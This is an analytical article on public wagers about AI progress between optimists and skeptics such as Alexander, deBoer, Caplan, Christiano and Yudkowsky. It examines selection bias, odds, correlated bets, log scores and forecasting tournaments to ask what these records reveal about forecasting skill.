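Alexander wouldn't bet on 2029. He replied that his median date for artificial general intelligence was the early 2030s, and that it might take a few more years to affect the economy so deeply. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026) quotes him as writing, "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game." This was a counteroffer, though the article describes it as accepting the wager with a longer deadline. In April 2026 Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal* still called the bet "proposed",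 and no agreed version seems to have followed.

The two men may not have disagreed much about 2029. At even odds, Alexander needed a better than 50% chance that at least one condition would fail, and both Kling and Manifold's traders put that chance at about 40%. If Alexander had accepted, the record would probably have gained a win for the skeptics. A bet on 2036 might have favored the optimist, since Kling expected many or all of the limits to fall within six to eight years. Neither bet is in the record, so it's hard to say which side the failed negotiation helped.

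DeBoer was most likely to lose on the condition about job categories, which could fail even if AI didn't transform the economy. Traders priced that condition at only 71%, compared with around 90% for most of the others. "Category" could mean one of 23 major groups or a narrow occupation such as interpreters and translators, which AI could plausibly halve on its own. In *zeshen's Shortform*, the forum user zeshen sided with deBoer on every condition except this one.

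If the 17 conditions were independent, those prices would give deBoer about a 13% chance of winning. The traders' 60% estimate makes sense only if they expected the conditions to hold or fail together.

### Did Brundage let Marcus off too easily?

Alexander did think that another optimist, Brundage, had accepted bad terms. Scene Wiki's *Miles Brundage* reproduces Alexander's January 2025 comments on the ten-task bet, in which he agreed with Besiroglu and others that Brundage had let Marcus off too easily. Marcus's public statements sounded to Alexander like a claim that modern AI is mostly hype, but the bet is on whether AI will produce Nobel-caliber science and Pulitzer-caliber books by the end of 2027. Alexander didn't blame Marcus for taking the best terms available.

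Alexander worried that AI might make a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026 but not quite write the book the bet requires, and that Marcus would then claim victory over the optimists. Alexander thought such a discovery would put progress at about the 95th percentile of what most people expected. His example isn't quite right, because missing the book would cost Brundage the bet only if AI also failed two of the other nine tasks. But he is right that the terms favor Marcus, and the odds strengthen his criticism, because Brundage risks ten times as much as Marcus.

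Brundage's terms look even worse beside the ones Marcus had offered Musk. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, required AI to do only three of five tasks by 2029. Four of the tasks, on films, novels, computer code and mathematical proofs, are also in Brundage's later bet, and the fifth was cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. AI can probably already do the tasks on novels and proofs, so an optimist who had taken that offer would need one more success in three years.

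Marcus could win his bet against Brundage but lose under his own earlier terms, with the same opinions and the same AI. If he wins, the record will show a win for the skeptics that depended heavily on which optimist agreed to bet.

Negotiation doesn't always move terms in the skeptic's favor. One of Caplan's readers at Econlib noticed that when Caplan offers to bet against a pundit's bold claim, the claim shrinks as they discuss how to measure it, which makes the bet easier for the pundit to win.

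### Caplan's winning streak

Caplan's overall record is the best-known example of winning by selecting bets carefully. The highest published count is 24 wins and no losses, which Barnett gave in 2023 when writing about his exam bet with Caplan. Caplan doesn't appear to have announced a loss since, but the count leaves out two pending bets he has said he expects to lose, the exam bet and one on climate change.

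Many of his wins came from betting against extreme claims. The list of bets that Caplan published in April 2016 includes wins against people who thought that France, Germany or Italy would abandon the euro by the end of 2010, or that US inflation would reach 10%. He also risked $200 to win $1 that Ron Paul would not be the next president, so he needed a 99.5% chance of winning just to break even. Eight of his first nine wins brought in $354 in total, less than the $500 he now expects to lose to Barnett. (The ninth was an offer of up to five $100 bets, and the list doesn't say how many people accepted.)

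Caplan was also good at finding people who would accept poor odds. The columnist Steven Pearlstein bet him $50 at even odds that Ted Cruz would win the 2016 Republican nomination. Readers of Caplan (2016) pointed out that Pearlstein could have gotten far better odds on Cruz in prediction markets.

When Caplan's record stood at 20–0, the economist Scott Sumner wrote at Econlib that he would have expected about 16 wins, because Caplan took the more sensible side. If Caplan had an 80% chance of winning each bet and the results were independent, the probability of 20 straight wins would be about one in 87, far higher than with coin tosses. Sumner still called the record extraordinary, and some of the bets were hard to win. In 2008, for example, Caplan bet that gasoline would cost no more than $3 a gallon, adjusted for inflation, ten years later.

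Caplan came very close to losing one of those 20 bets, which would have made his record 19–1. In 2008 he bet $100 at even odds that no country with more than 10 million people would officially leave the European Union before January 1, 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016, but negotiations took so long that it didn't leave until January 31, 2020, 30 days after the deadline.

A commenter on a post by Caplan argued that such a loss would have been a technicality, because the original dispute was about whether the union was about to collapse. Another replied that one member leaving was a very bad test of that, and that both men had been overconfident in choosing it. Either way, an unbroken streak exaggerates how reliably Caplan was winning.

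Caplan has never said how many bets he turned down, as a commenter on *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment, difficulty of using bets* observed. He does have a partial answer to the charge of picking easy opponents. He promotes a "Bettor's Oath", quoted by Metaculus, in which people promise that when challenged they will bet on what they said, refine it or take it back. Someone who kept the oath couldn't ignore a strong challenger. But they could still end the disagreement without a bet by refining or withdrawing the claim, so the record would omit some disagreements even if everyone kept the oath.

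Caplan's streak is also weak evidence about AI in particular. A commenter at Econlib (2017) thought that 14 wins on one subject would be much more impressive than one win on each of 14 subjects. Caplan's wins were mostly about elections, prices and unemployment, and he lost when he applied his habit of betting against dramatic claims to AI and economics exams.

### Ten wins each can look like eight to four

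Some bets are mentioned publicly only in passing, or not at all. In *Forecasting Thread* (2020), someone who expected transformative AI within about five years mentioned a $1,000 to $100 bet with an unnamed person. A reader of deBoer claimed to have bet the AI Futures team, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, that US growth would stay below a very high limit. There is no good evidence on which side keeps more of its bets private.

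The winner of a bet is usually the one who reports the result. The economist David Henderson lost a bet to Bryan Caplan about college enrollment. In *I Lose a Bet with Bryan Caplan*, Henderson (2022) thinks he was the first loser to contact Caplan before Caplan contacted him. By then Caplan had won more than 20 times.

Suppose optimists and skeptics win ten bets each, and people write up 80% of the optimists' wins but only 40% of the skeptics'. A search would find eight wins for optimists and four for skeptics, so optimists would seem to win two-thirds of the time when they actually won half. Searching harder wouldn't recover the other eight results if nobody wrote them down.

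Those percentages are invented, but a gap in that direction is plausible. When AI does something new, it makes the news, and the bettor who predicted it has a good story. A skeptic usually wins because a date passes and nothing has happened. If people had written up every optimist win in the widest count but only about 70% of the skeptics' wins, that would be enough to make a 7–7 tie look like a 7–5 lead for the optimists.

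The few known cases don't show that skeptics' wins get less publicity than optimists' wins. No one has announced Lee's apparent win on driverless cars or Kelvin's on Olympiad gold. Christiano publicized about a dozen wins for skeptics by writing about his own losses, while the optimist who beat Yudkowsky on AlphaGo remains anonymous.

### A small circle

The record also depends on very few people. At least one of Levy, Christiano, Barnett and Besiroglu took part in seven of the twelve bets in the widest count. At least four of the eight bets made since 2016 were discussed on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. Caplan or Grilo is the skeptic in four of the nine open bets listed earlier, or five of ten with Caplan's new bet with Colbourn included.

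The "skeptics" who lost recent bets include people who took rapid AI progress seriously. Christiano bet against Olympiad gold while giving a 30% chance to a very abrupt rise in AI capabilities, and Barnett was studying AI trends for a living within a year of offering the milestones bet. Both lost to people who expected even faster progress. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype disagrees with both sides of those bets, and people with that view have rarely bet at all. The optimists' wins since 2022 are therefore better evidence about a dispute within one community than about the wider public argument.

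### A register of offers

All of this makes betting look like a poor test of judgment, but the usual alternative is punditry that nobody scores. One reader responding to deBoer's offer called it "pathetic" to think that an opinion matters only if its author will bet on it, and another complained that bets lead to endless lawyering over definitions. Others replied that crazy predictions are an easy way to attract readers. A bet makes a pundit write down exactly what they expect, so neither side can later claim to have meant something else.

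The defenders are right about how bets compare with published predictions. Published predictions also have selection problems, and forecasters often grade their own. The record of bets is small and uneven, but it includes losses that Christiano, Barnett and Litt admitted in public, and readers can check the wording of most of the bets.

A public register would fix some of the gaps if it included every offer, even those nobody accepted. One of deBoer's readers recalled the betting books of British gentlemen's clubs, which let every member see who had failed to pay. A modern version could list each offer on the day someone makes it, with the proposed terms, odds and deadline, and then add any reply. A neutral editor would check the result at the deadline and record it, even if the winner had no blog and the loser didn't admit losing.

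Two existing records describe bets that were made but omit offers that failed. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* lists each person's stake, from MacAskill's $10,000 to Ho's $200,000, and shows that one man put up most of the skeptics' money. Caplan (2020) turned his list of bets into a public spreadsheet and offered to witness other people's bets.

In a full register, deBoer's entry would show an offer for 2029, a counteroffer for 2036 and no agreement. Readers could see that Alexander had refused the date rather than the whole idea, and a compiler could work out how often each side declines bets and at what odds. A register couldn't include people who never make offers. Some users would also post terms that no sensible person would accept, to boast that nobody dared to bet, but publishing the odds would at least make that trick easy to spot.

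## What a small record can show about forecasting skill

Even a complete register would leave most bettors with only a few results, and with so few, a bettor can easily get a good record by luck. Suppose Okafor, the engineer from the invented bet on translation, makes eight more bets about AI at even odds, always as the optimist, and wins seven. Eight coin tosses have 256 equally likely outcomes. One of these gives eight wins and eight give exactly seven, so someone guessing would do at least this well 9 times in 256, or 3.5% of the time.

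The chance that Okafor was merely lucky is a different figure, because it also depends on how common good bettors are. Suppose one bettor in ten wins 75% of such bets in the long run and the rest are guessing. If a thousand people made eight bets each, about 37 of the good bettors and 32 of the guessers would win seven or more. Okafor would then be only slightly more likely to be a good bettor than a lucky guesser.

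The number of people betting also matters. If 20 people each guess on eight bets with even odds, there is a 51% chance that at least one of them wins seven or more, and that person is the most likely to write about their results.

Okafor's record of seven wins in eight bets also fits a wide range of abilities. The 95% interval for his true win rate, the share of similar bets he would win in the very long run, goes from about 47% to nearly 100%. Someone with a true rate of 47% would win seven or more of eight bets only 2.5% of the time, and someone with a true rate of 99.7% would win seven or fewer equally rarely. The interval just includes 50%, so we can't quite rule out that he was guessing.

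### Correcting for the odds

The odds greatly affect what the same seven wins show about a bettor's skill. In the table, a bettor with "no edge" wins just often enough to break even at the given odds.

| Stakes on each bet | Break-even point | Chance that a bettor with no edge wins at least seven | Profit from seven wins and a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks $3 to win $1 | 75% | 37% | $4 |
| Risks $1 to win $1 | 50% | 3.5% | $6 |
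| Risks $1 to win $3 | 25% | 0.04% | $20 |

Brundage's bet with Marcus is a more extreme version of the top row. At 10:1, he has to be right about 91% of the time to break even. If he won nine bets like it and lost the tenth, he would be $2,000 worse off. Winning this one bet would therefore be little evidence of whether the odds were sensible. A loss would be more informative, because it should happen at most about 9% of the time if he was right to accept.

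### Scoring the probabilities

Counting wins ignores how confident each person was. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, calls counting correct yes-or-no predictions "an extremely inefficient procedure" for comparing forecasters. If forecasters state probabilities, a *log score* uses more of the information. This score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. In base 2, it is measured in bits, the unit Christiano and Yudkowsky used for their Olympiad bet.

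A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, and one who said 50% scores −1 whatever happens. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome a probability of zero scores minus infinity. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes this happening in football forecasting contests at the University of York, where some players gambled on forecasts of complete certainty near the end.

| Result | Yudkowsky, who said 16% | Christiano, who said 8% | Difference |
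|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold (what happened) | −2.64 | −3.64 | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| AI doesn't win gold | −0.25 | −0.12 | 0.13 bits to Christiano |

Yudkowsky won the bet but scored worse than a forecast of 50% would have. A reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* who posted an estimate of 30% scored −1.74 bits, almost one bit better than Yudkowsky.

Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than one bit of credit if AI won gold, and encouraged him to name a higher probability in advance. Yudkowsky stayed at 16%. With a forecast of 30%, he would have gained 1.9 bits relative to Christiano's 8%, but he would have lost 0.39 bits if AI had failed.

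The bet was unlikely to show much about either man. If 16% was the correct probability, Yudkowsky would gain only 0.05 bits on average, because he would usually lose a little and occasionally win a whole bit. He would need about 20 independent bets like this to gain one bit on average. Observers also mostly wanted to know whose general picture of AI was right, which is only loosely connected to a quick guess about the Olympiad.

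The log score is closely linked to betting, as MacKay explains using the *Kelly* rule. The rule gives the share of their money a bettor should stake to make it grow fastest in the long run. At even odds, someone with a 60% chance of winning should stake 20%. A win then multiplies their money by 1.2, and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. These are also the ratios of the bettor's probability to the 50% implied by the odds: 60/50 for a win and 40/50 for a loss. So the bettor's log score, minus the score of someone who believed the odds, equals the logarithm of the factor by which the bettor's money changed.

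Scoring Brundage this way requires another forecast to compare with his, such as the 17% chance of winning that Metaculus forecasters gave him. If his own probability was the 91% he needed to break even at his odds, he will score 2.4 bits better than they do if he wins and 3.2 bits worse if he loses. Marcus can't be given a log score because he never published a probability, and neither did most bettors in the record.

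### When one advance decides several bets

All these calculations assume that the bets are independent, but AI bets often aren't. A better language model may write better proofs, follow image prompts more accurately and earn higher marks in economics. If Okafor bet on all three, he could win three times because of one advance.

The *effective number of bets* corrects for this. It is the number of independent bets that would carry as much information as the related ones:

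effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of bets and *ρ* (rho) is the average correlation between their results. A correlation of 0 means the results are unrelated, and 1 means they always go the same way. At 0.5, Okafor would win each even-odds bet half the time, but if he won one, his chance of winning any other would rise to 75%. His eight bets would then be worth

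8 / (1 + 7 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent bets.

Okafor won seven of eight bets, a win rate of 87.5%, which is 37.5 points above guessing. If the bets were independent, the standard deviation of a guesser's win rate over eight bets would be 17.7 points, so Okafor's result would stand out. If the correlation between bets were 0.5, the standard deviation would be 37.5 points, the same size as Okafor's lead over guessing, and the result would be unremarkable.

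More bets of the same kind would add little evidence. Twenty would count as 1.9 independent bets and a hundred as just under 2, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*.

The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and a dozen bets are too few to measure the true figure. Some bets clearly belong together, though. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) covers events that come in blocks, where every event in a block turns out the same way. A hundred events in blocks of ten then count as ten. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* and the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky form such a block, since the same medals decided both.

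### How many bets would be enough

A forecaster who wins 60% of bets at even odds would have respectable skill, making an average profit of 20 cents per dollar staked. Telling that forecaster from a guesser takes about 150 independent bets. If the test is to win at least 86 of them, a guesser will pass about 4% of the time and the 60% forecaster about 77%. With eight bets and a pass mark of seven, the guesser passes 3.5% of the time and the 60% forecaster only 11%.

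Larger advantages take fewer bets to detect. A forecaster who wins 75% of the time needs only about 23 bets to pass a similar test, whereas one who wins 55% needs more than 600. Halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of bets needed. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proves that the same relationship holds for forecasting contests. Any method that reliably picks a nearly best forecaster needs a number of events that grows with 1/*ε*², where *ε* is the acceptable gap in accuracy between that forecaster and the best one.

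Even a slight correlation between bets can make it impossible to build a record equivalent to 150 independent bets. For someone who always takes the same side, an average correlation of 0.01 would limit the record to the equivalent of 100 independent bets, however many bets they made.

Scoring probabilities helps, but luck still matters. MacKay compares a perfect forecaster, who knows the true chance of every event, with one whose probabilities are always 10 points off. The worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of scoring better over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay won the department's first contest, on the 2010 World Cup, by 0.002 over a colleague who had copied the bookmakers. He thinks a margin of about 0.02 would be needed to be nearly sure that the winner was the best forecaster.

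With more contestants, the winner can be an even worse guide to who is best. Aldous simulated contests of 100 questions among 300 people, whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 points. The winner was most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the very best never won. The best forecasters gave nearly the same probabilities, so they got nearly the same scores. Less accurate people made more varied errors, and a few of them by luck erred toward what actually happened.

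This result depends on the model's assumptions. When Aldous made even the best contestants less accurate, they won more often. He also warns that his main model ignores the similar mistakes real forecasters tend to make because they read the same evidence. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that whoever made the most spectacular correct call about AI is the best at forecasting it.

### Judgment, lean and luck

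If Okafor's wins were not just luck, he might be good at judging particular questions. For example, he might notice that a supposedly hard test contains mostly easy problems. Or he might have a *lean*, a general expectation that AI will advance quickly, which happened to be right for the years in which he bet. Someone with a lean can win many bets without knowing anything about the individual questions.

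Frongillo and colleagues give an example of how misleading this can be. A hidden coin toss makes every event on a list either 25% or 75% likely, so before the toss the right probability for each event is 50%. Suppose one forecaster says 50% for every event, a second says 25%, and a third says 75%. The first forecaster will look worse than one of the other two, despite having given the right probability.

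If 30 of 40 such events about AI come true, a person who gave each a 75% chance beats one who gave each a 50% chance by 7.5 bits on the log score, or odds of more than 180 to one. The winner made only one correct guess, about a coin toss, even though the score looks like overwhelming evidence of skill. If only 10 events had come true, the same person would have lost by 24 bits.

It is easier to tell skill from general optimism or pessimism about AI when a bettor has taken both sides. Suppose AI claims come true 75% of the time in some period. An optimist who knows nothing else and always bets that AI will succeed has a 37% chance of winning at least seven of eight bets. Someone who backs AI in four randomly chosen bets and opposes it in the other four has less than a 2% chance of doing as well. A bettor who won that many while taking both sides probably knew something about the individual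 questions.

Barnett attributed his expected loss on the seven milestones to both a lean toward long timelines and poor judgment. He wrote on Manifold that his timelines were "simply too long" and that he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones.

Besiroglu took the same side as Barnett and conceded in December 2023. Fifteen months later he took the optimist's side against Litt, and he won when Litt conceded in 2026. One loss and one win are almost no evidence of his overall skill. If he had given himself a 70% chance of winning the milestones contract that ended in 2026 and a 50% chance of beating Litt, he would have lost 0.7 bits and then gained 1 relative to the break-even points, for a net gain of about a quarter of a bit.

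Besiroglu lost a bet as a skeptic, then bet on the optimistic side, which suggests that his expectations about AI had changed. The two bets covered different tasks, so he could consistently have held both views. But if he did become more optimistic, his loss as a skeptic is weaker evidence about his judgment now than a simple count of wins and losses would suggest.

Besiroglu may also have changed his view along with everyone else. By March 2025, AI had already passed 90% on MATH. Still, Litt knew about the same progress and offered him odds at which he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. Litt told Be Giant that claims about AI at the time were "dramatically overhyped", although many had since come true. Besiroglu could win without believing the hype about the 2025 models, as long as he expected faster improvement than Litt did.

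If losers could cancel their losses by saying they had changed their minds, a betting record would mean nothing. A new bet at least tests the revised view. Barnett also made one, against Caplan, two months before he conceded the milestones. Besiroglu's other bet, on deep learning against program synthesis, could be more revealing. It is about which method will work, so he can't win it just by expecting AI in general to advance quickly. Traders gave him an 87% chance of winning in early 2025.

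### How Tetlock measures skill

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, is best known for testing whether some people are better forecasters than others. His approach starts with precise questions and numerical probabilities. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) notes that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, which makes a vague forecast nearly impossible to refute. It also describes two excuses people make when they are wrong: the event almost happened, or it will happen eventually. Both excuses come up in AI bets, and the second would have been true for the chess optimists.

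Bets also require precise terms, but Tetlock's tournaments ask far more questions. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a paper Tetlock co-wrote, describe how the method worked in contests that a US intelligence research agency funded between 2011 and 2015:

1. Volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea, and could revise them as news came in.
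2. The researchers gave each forecast a Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened. Lower is better. Someone who says 70% and sees the event happen scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18.
3. Each year they picked out the most accurate 2% as "superforecasters" and put them in elite teams.
4. They then watched whether those people stayed accurate on new questions.

Checking whether forecasters do well again does the most to separate skill from luck, because being lucky once doesn't make a forecaster more likely to be lucky again. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the correlation between one year's performance and the next was 0.65. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status, compared with about 2% if the rankings had been pure luck.

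AI Impacts reports that random guessing would have scored 0.53 in the second year, while the best superforecaster scored 0.14. Some superforecasters slipped back toward the average, as one would expect if luck had helped them at first.

The 70% figure probably overstates how much individual skill the researchers had found. Forecasters who worked in teams did better than those who worked alone, so joining an elite team would have helped a superforecaster stay near the top. Aldous also questions whether doing well in one tournament is strong evidence of ability. But such a high correlation across all forecasters is hard to explain by luck.

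*Human judgement forecasting tournaments*, a much smaller study that tested public health practitioners in England during the COVID-19 pandemic, found minimal correlation between people's results in two tournaments. This is weak evidence against Tetlock's finding because only nine people took part in both. With so few, a standard test would miss a true correlation of 0.65 about half the time.

Mellers and colleagues also discuss a model that divides improvements in accuracy into less bias, less random noise and better information. Bias here means a tendency to put probabilities too high or too low. Over half of the gains from training, teamwork and elite teams came from reducing noise, although the researchers had expected training to work mainly by reducing bias. Much of forecasting skill may therefore be consistency, which a couple of bets on AI can't reveal.

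### Applying the method to the AI bets

Optimists lead 7–5 in the widest count of AI bets. Someone guessing at random would win at least seven of twelve bets 39% of the time, and the 95% interval for the optimists' true win rate runs from 28% to 85%. Before any correction, the total is compatible with a large advantage for either side.

The table compares the results with the odds. It leaves out Kelvin's bet with Vassar because the odds are unknown, and it uses the even-odds contract for the seven milestones. The optimists' break-even points add up to the number of wins they would expect with no edge.

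| Count | Bets with known odds | Optimist wins expected with no edge | Actual optimist wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widest | 11 | 5.2 | 6 |
| Deadline has passed | 8 | 3.6 | 3 |

Optimists won six of the eleven bets in the widest count, slightly more than the odds implied, and three of the eight in the strict count, slightly fewer than the odds implied. If the odds gave the true chances of winning, optimists would win six or more of the eleven 42% of the time, and three or fewer of the eight 47% of the time. Neither count therefore shows that optimists or skeptics forecast better than the odds. The strict count is the fairer test because it avoids early-settlement bias.

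Correlation between the bets weakens the evidence further. The bets from 2016 or earlier are probably almost uncorrelated with those made since 2022, so it makes sense to treat them as separate groups. If the correlation within each group is 0.5, the twelve bets are worth between three and four independent ones. If it is 0.2, they are worth about six.

Optimists won all four of the recent bets whose deadlines have passed, which makes the split by date look more impressive than the totals. But those wins depended on only two separate results, Olympiad gold and Alexander's pictures. Three of the four depended on the medal. Without it, on the literal wording, AI would have met only one of the seven milestones in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, and they would have won.

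How surprising those two results are depends on whose probabilities one uses. The odds between Yudkowsky and Christiano implied a 12% chance of gold, and Alexander's bet was at even odds, so the chance of both coming true was 6% if they were independent. But Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected AI to fail. In 2022, a trader pushed Manifold's price down from 58% to 40%. With 40% in place of 12%, the chance of both is 20%, or about 32% if the two results had a correlation of 0.5.

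The skeptics' five early wins are also weaker evidence once related bets are combined. At even odds, the chance of winning five bets in a row is about 3%. If Levy's two bets count as one result and the two driving bets as another, the streak is three wins, which has a 12.5% chance. Sorting twelve bets by date, subject and odds is also likely to turn up some striking pattern, so these percentages probably make the split look a little more surprising than it is.

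If the recent wins reflect more than luck, a general lean toward optimism explains them better than anyone's judgment of particular questions. No bettor won more than one of the seven bets that optimists won in the widest count. The winners bet on different subjects, but they all expected AI to do the thing in question. Barnett and Besiroglu had lost as skeptics before they won.

The record contains far too few bets per person to measure individual forecasting skill. Levy has the best score, with two wins and no losses, but someone guessing at random would win both bets a quarter of the time, and Levy was betting on his own chess. Christiano has the worst score, and he is one of the few bettors who published probabilities for both of their results. He gave driverless taxis a 60% chance and Olympiad gold an 8% chance. His log scores were −1.3 and −3.6, about three bits worse in total than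 if he had said 50% both times. General optimism or pessimism about AI can't explain both misses, since he overestimated progress on driverless cars and underestimated progress in mathematics.

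## How larger sets of forecasts compare with the bets

Forecasting tournaments avoid several problems with bets. The organizers choose the questions, everyone answers the same ones, and nobody has to find an opponent who will accept the odds. In the bets, optimists did best on mathematics and language, and skeptics did best on self-driving cars. If that pattern reflects how AI has developed, and not just who happened to bet, it should also appear in forecasts by large groups.

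### A tournament with 38 answers

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts in relevant fields took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to AI achievements that later occurred.

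| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The experts' log score was six bits better over the four results, which would mean odds of about 65 to one in their favor if the results were independent. But better language models drove all four, so the results are closer to one or two independent surprises than to four. The Olympiad question also has early-settlement bias, because it asked for a year and the organizers could score it by 2025 only because AI had already won. The other three results show the same pattern without that bias.

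Christiano was the skeptic in his Olympiad bet with Yudkowsky, but his forecast of 8% was almost the same as the experts'. If he had bet against a typical superforecaster instead, at odds between 2.3% and 8%, he would have been the optimist and would have won.

Superforecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the total was 0.01 million. The experts missed by more on both, with forecasts of $3.50 and 0.60 million tons. The experts therefore expected more than the superforecasters did from both AI and green technology, but were more accurate only about AI. Like robots and driverless cars, hydrogen plants and carbon capture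 machines have to be built and paid for, which suggests that whatever delays the robots and cars may not be specific to AI.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individuals in both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but they didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median did not clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

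The organizers also checked whether forecasters' short-run accuracy was related to their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. People who feared AI were no better or worse at predicting the next three years than people who didn't. The organizers could have missed a weak link, because 38 questions, most of them not about AI, are only a rough measure of anyone's accuracy. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a good record of forecasting AI benchmarks as evidence that someone can predict whether AI will be dangerous.

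### When the surprises began

Forecasters had already underestimated AI on these tests before the tournament. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest for professional forecasters that the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in mid-2021. They expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Minerva scored over 50%, a result that also made Barnett less confident in his bet on seven milestones. In a second contest, for 2023, forecasters' predictions were again too low, although they had seen the first result.

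Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were much closer. The MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had expected slightly more. The MMLU score, 86.4%, fell at his 66th percentile, so he had expected slightly less. With only two questions he may have been lucky, but at least one expert did not consistently underestimate progress.

The older evidence is less one-sided than the claim in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI has surprised experts for over a decade. Dillon's 2021 analysis of 41 Metaculus questions found that, once the unanswered questions were included, forecasters had if anything expected too much progress. Together with Steinhardt's contests, this suggests that the underestimates began around 2021. Optimists also started winning the bets around then, after skeptics had won the earlier ones. The forecasts therefore give some support to the idea that a bet's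 outcome depends on its date as well as its subject.

Most surveys of AI researchers can't be scored yet because they ask about events decades away, but they record people changing their minds. In the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 2,778 researchers gave a median date of 2047 for human-level AI, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers were responding to evidence or continuing an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years away. It also warns that the wording of a question, the choice of respondents and the numbers they have just seen can affect the answers.

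One survey question already has a fairly clear answer. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers were asked when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the flow of fluids, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

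### What forecasters expected of 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest recruited 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, to forecast AI progress over the year. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the forecasters leaned heavily toward the optimists. Epoch AI analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

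Forecasters could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The last column shows how often it did.

| Question | Starting point | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (an expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixes to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
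| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

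The forecasts on the five benchmarks were good. Two medians were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. On average, the ranges contained the result 81% of the time, close to the 80% expected from perfectly calibrated forecasters.

Forecasters erred most on annualized revenue (the current rate of sales converted to a full year), which grew nearly fivefold, more than they expected. Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave an outdated starting figure for OpenAI. The correct total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19 billion. They overestimated the growth in public concern, which barely rose.

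The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models, and OpenAI raised three of them. Forecasters had thought an increase likely for hacking (60%) and for models acting on their own (65%), but gave only a 30% chance of one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many doubted that a model could give a beginner much help with such weapons. These ratings are OpenAI's judgments of what its models can do, so they are closer to test results than to measures of actual harm.

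On FrontierMath, a single announcement turned forecasters' underestimate into a slight overestimate. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was around 30% below the final result, while the median from those who answered afterwards was around 10% above it.

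### The results for 2026 so far

AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026, and the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists benchmarks, revenue and public opinion among its subjects. The survey closed in January, and most of its questions can't be scored until the year ends.

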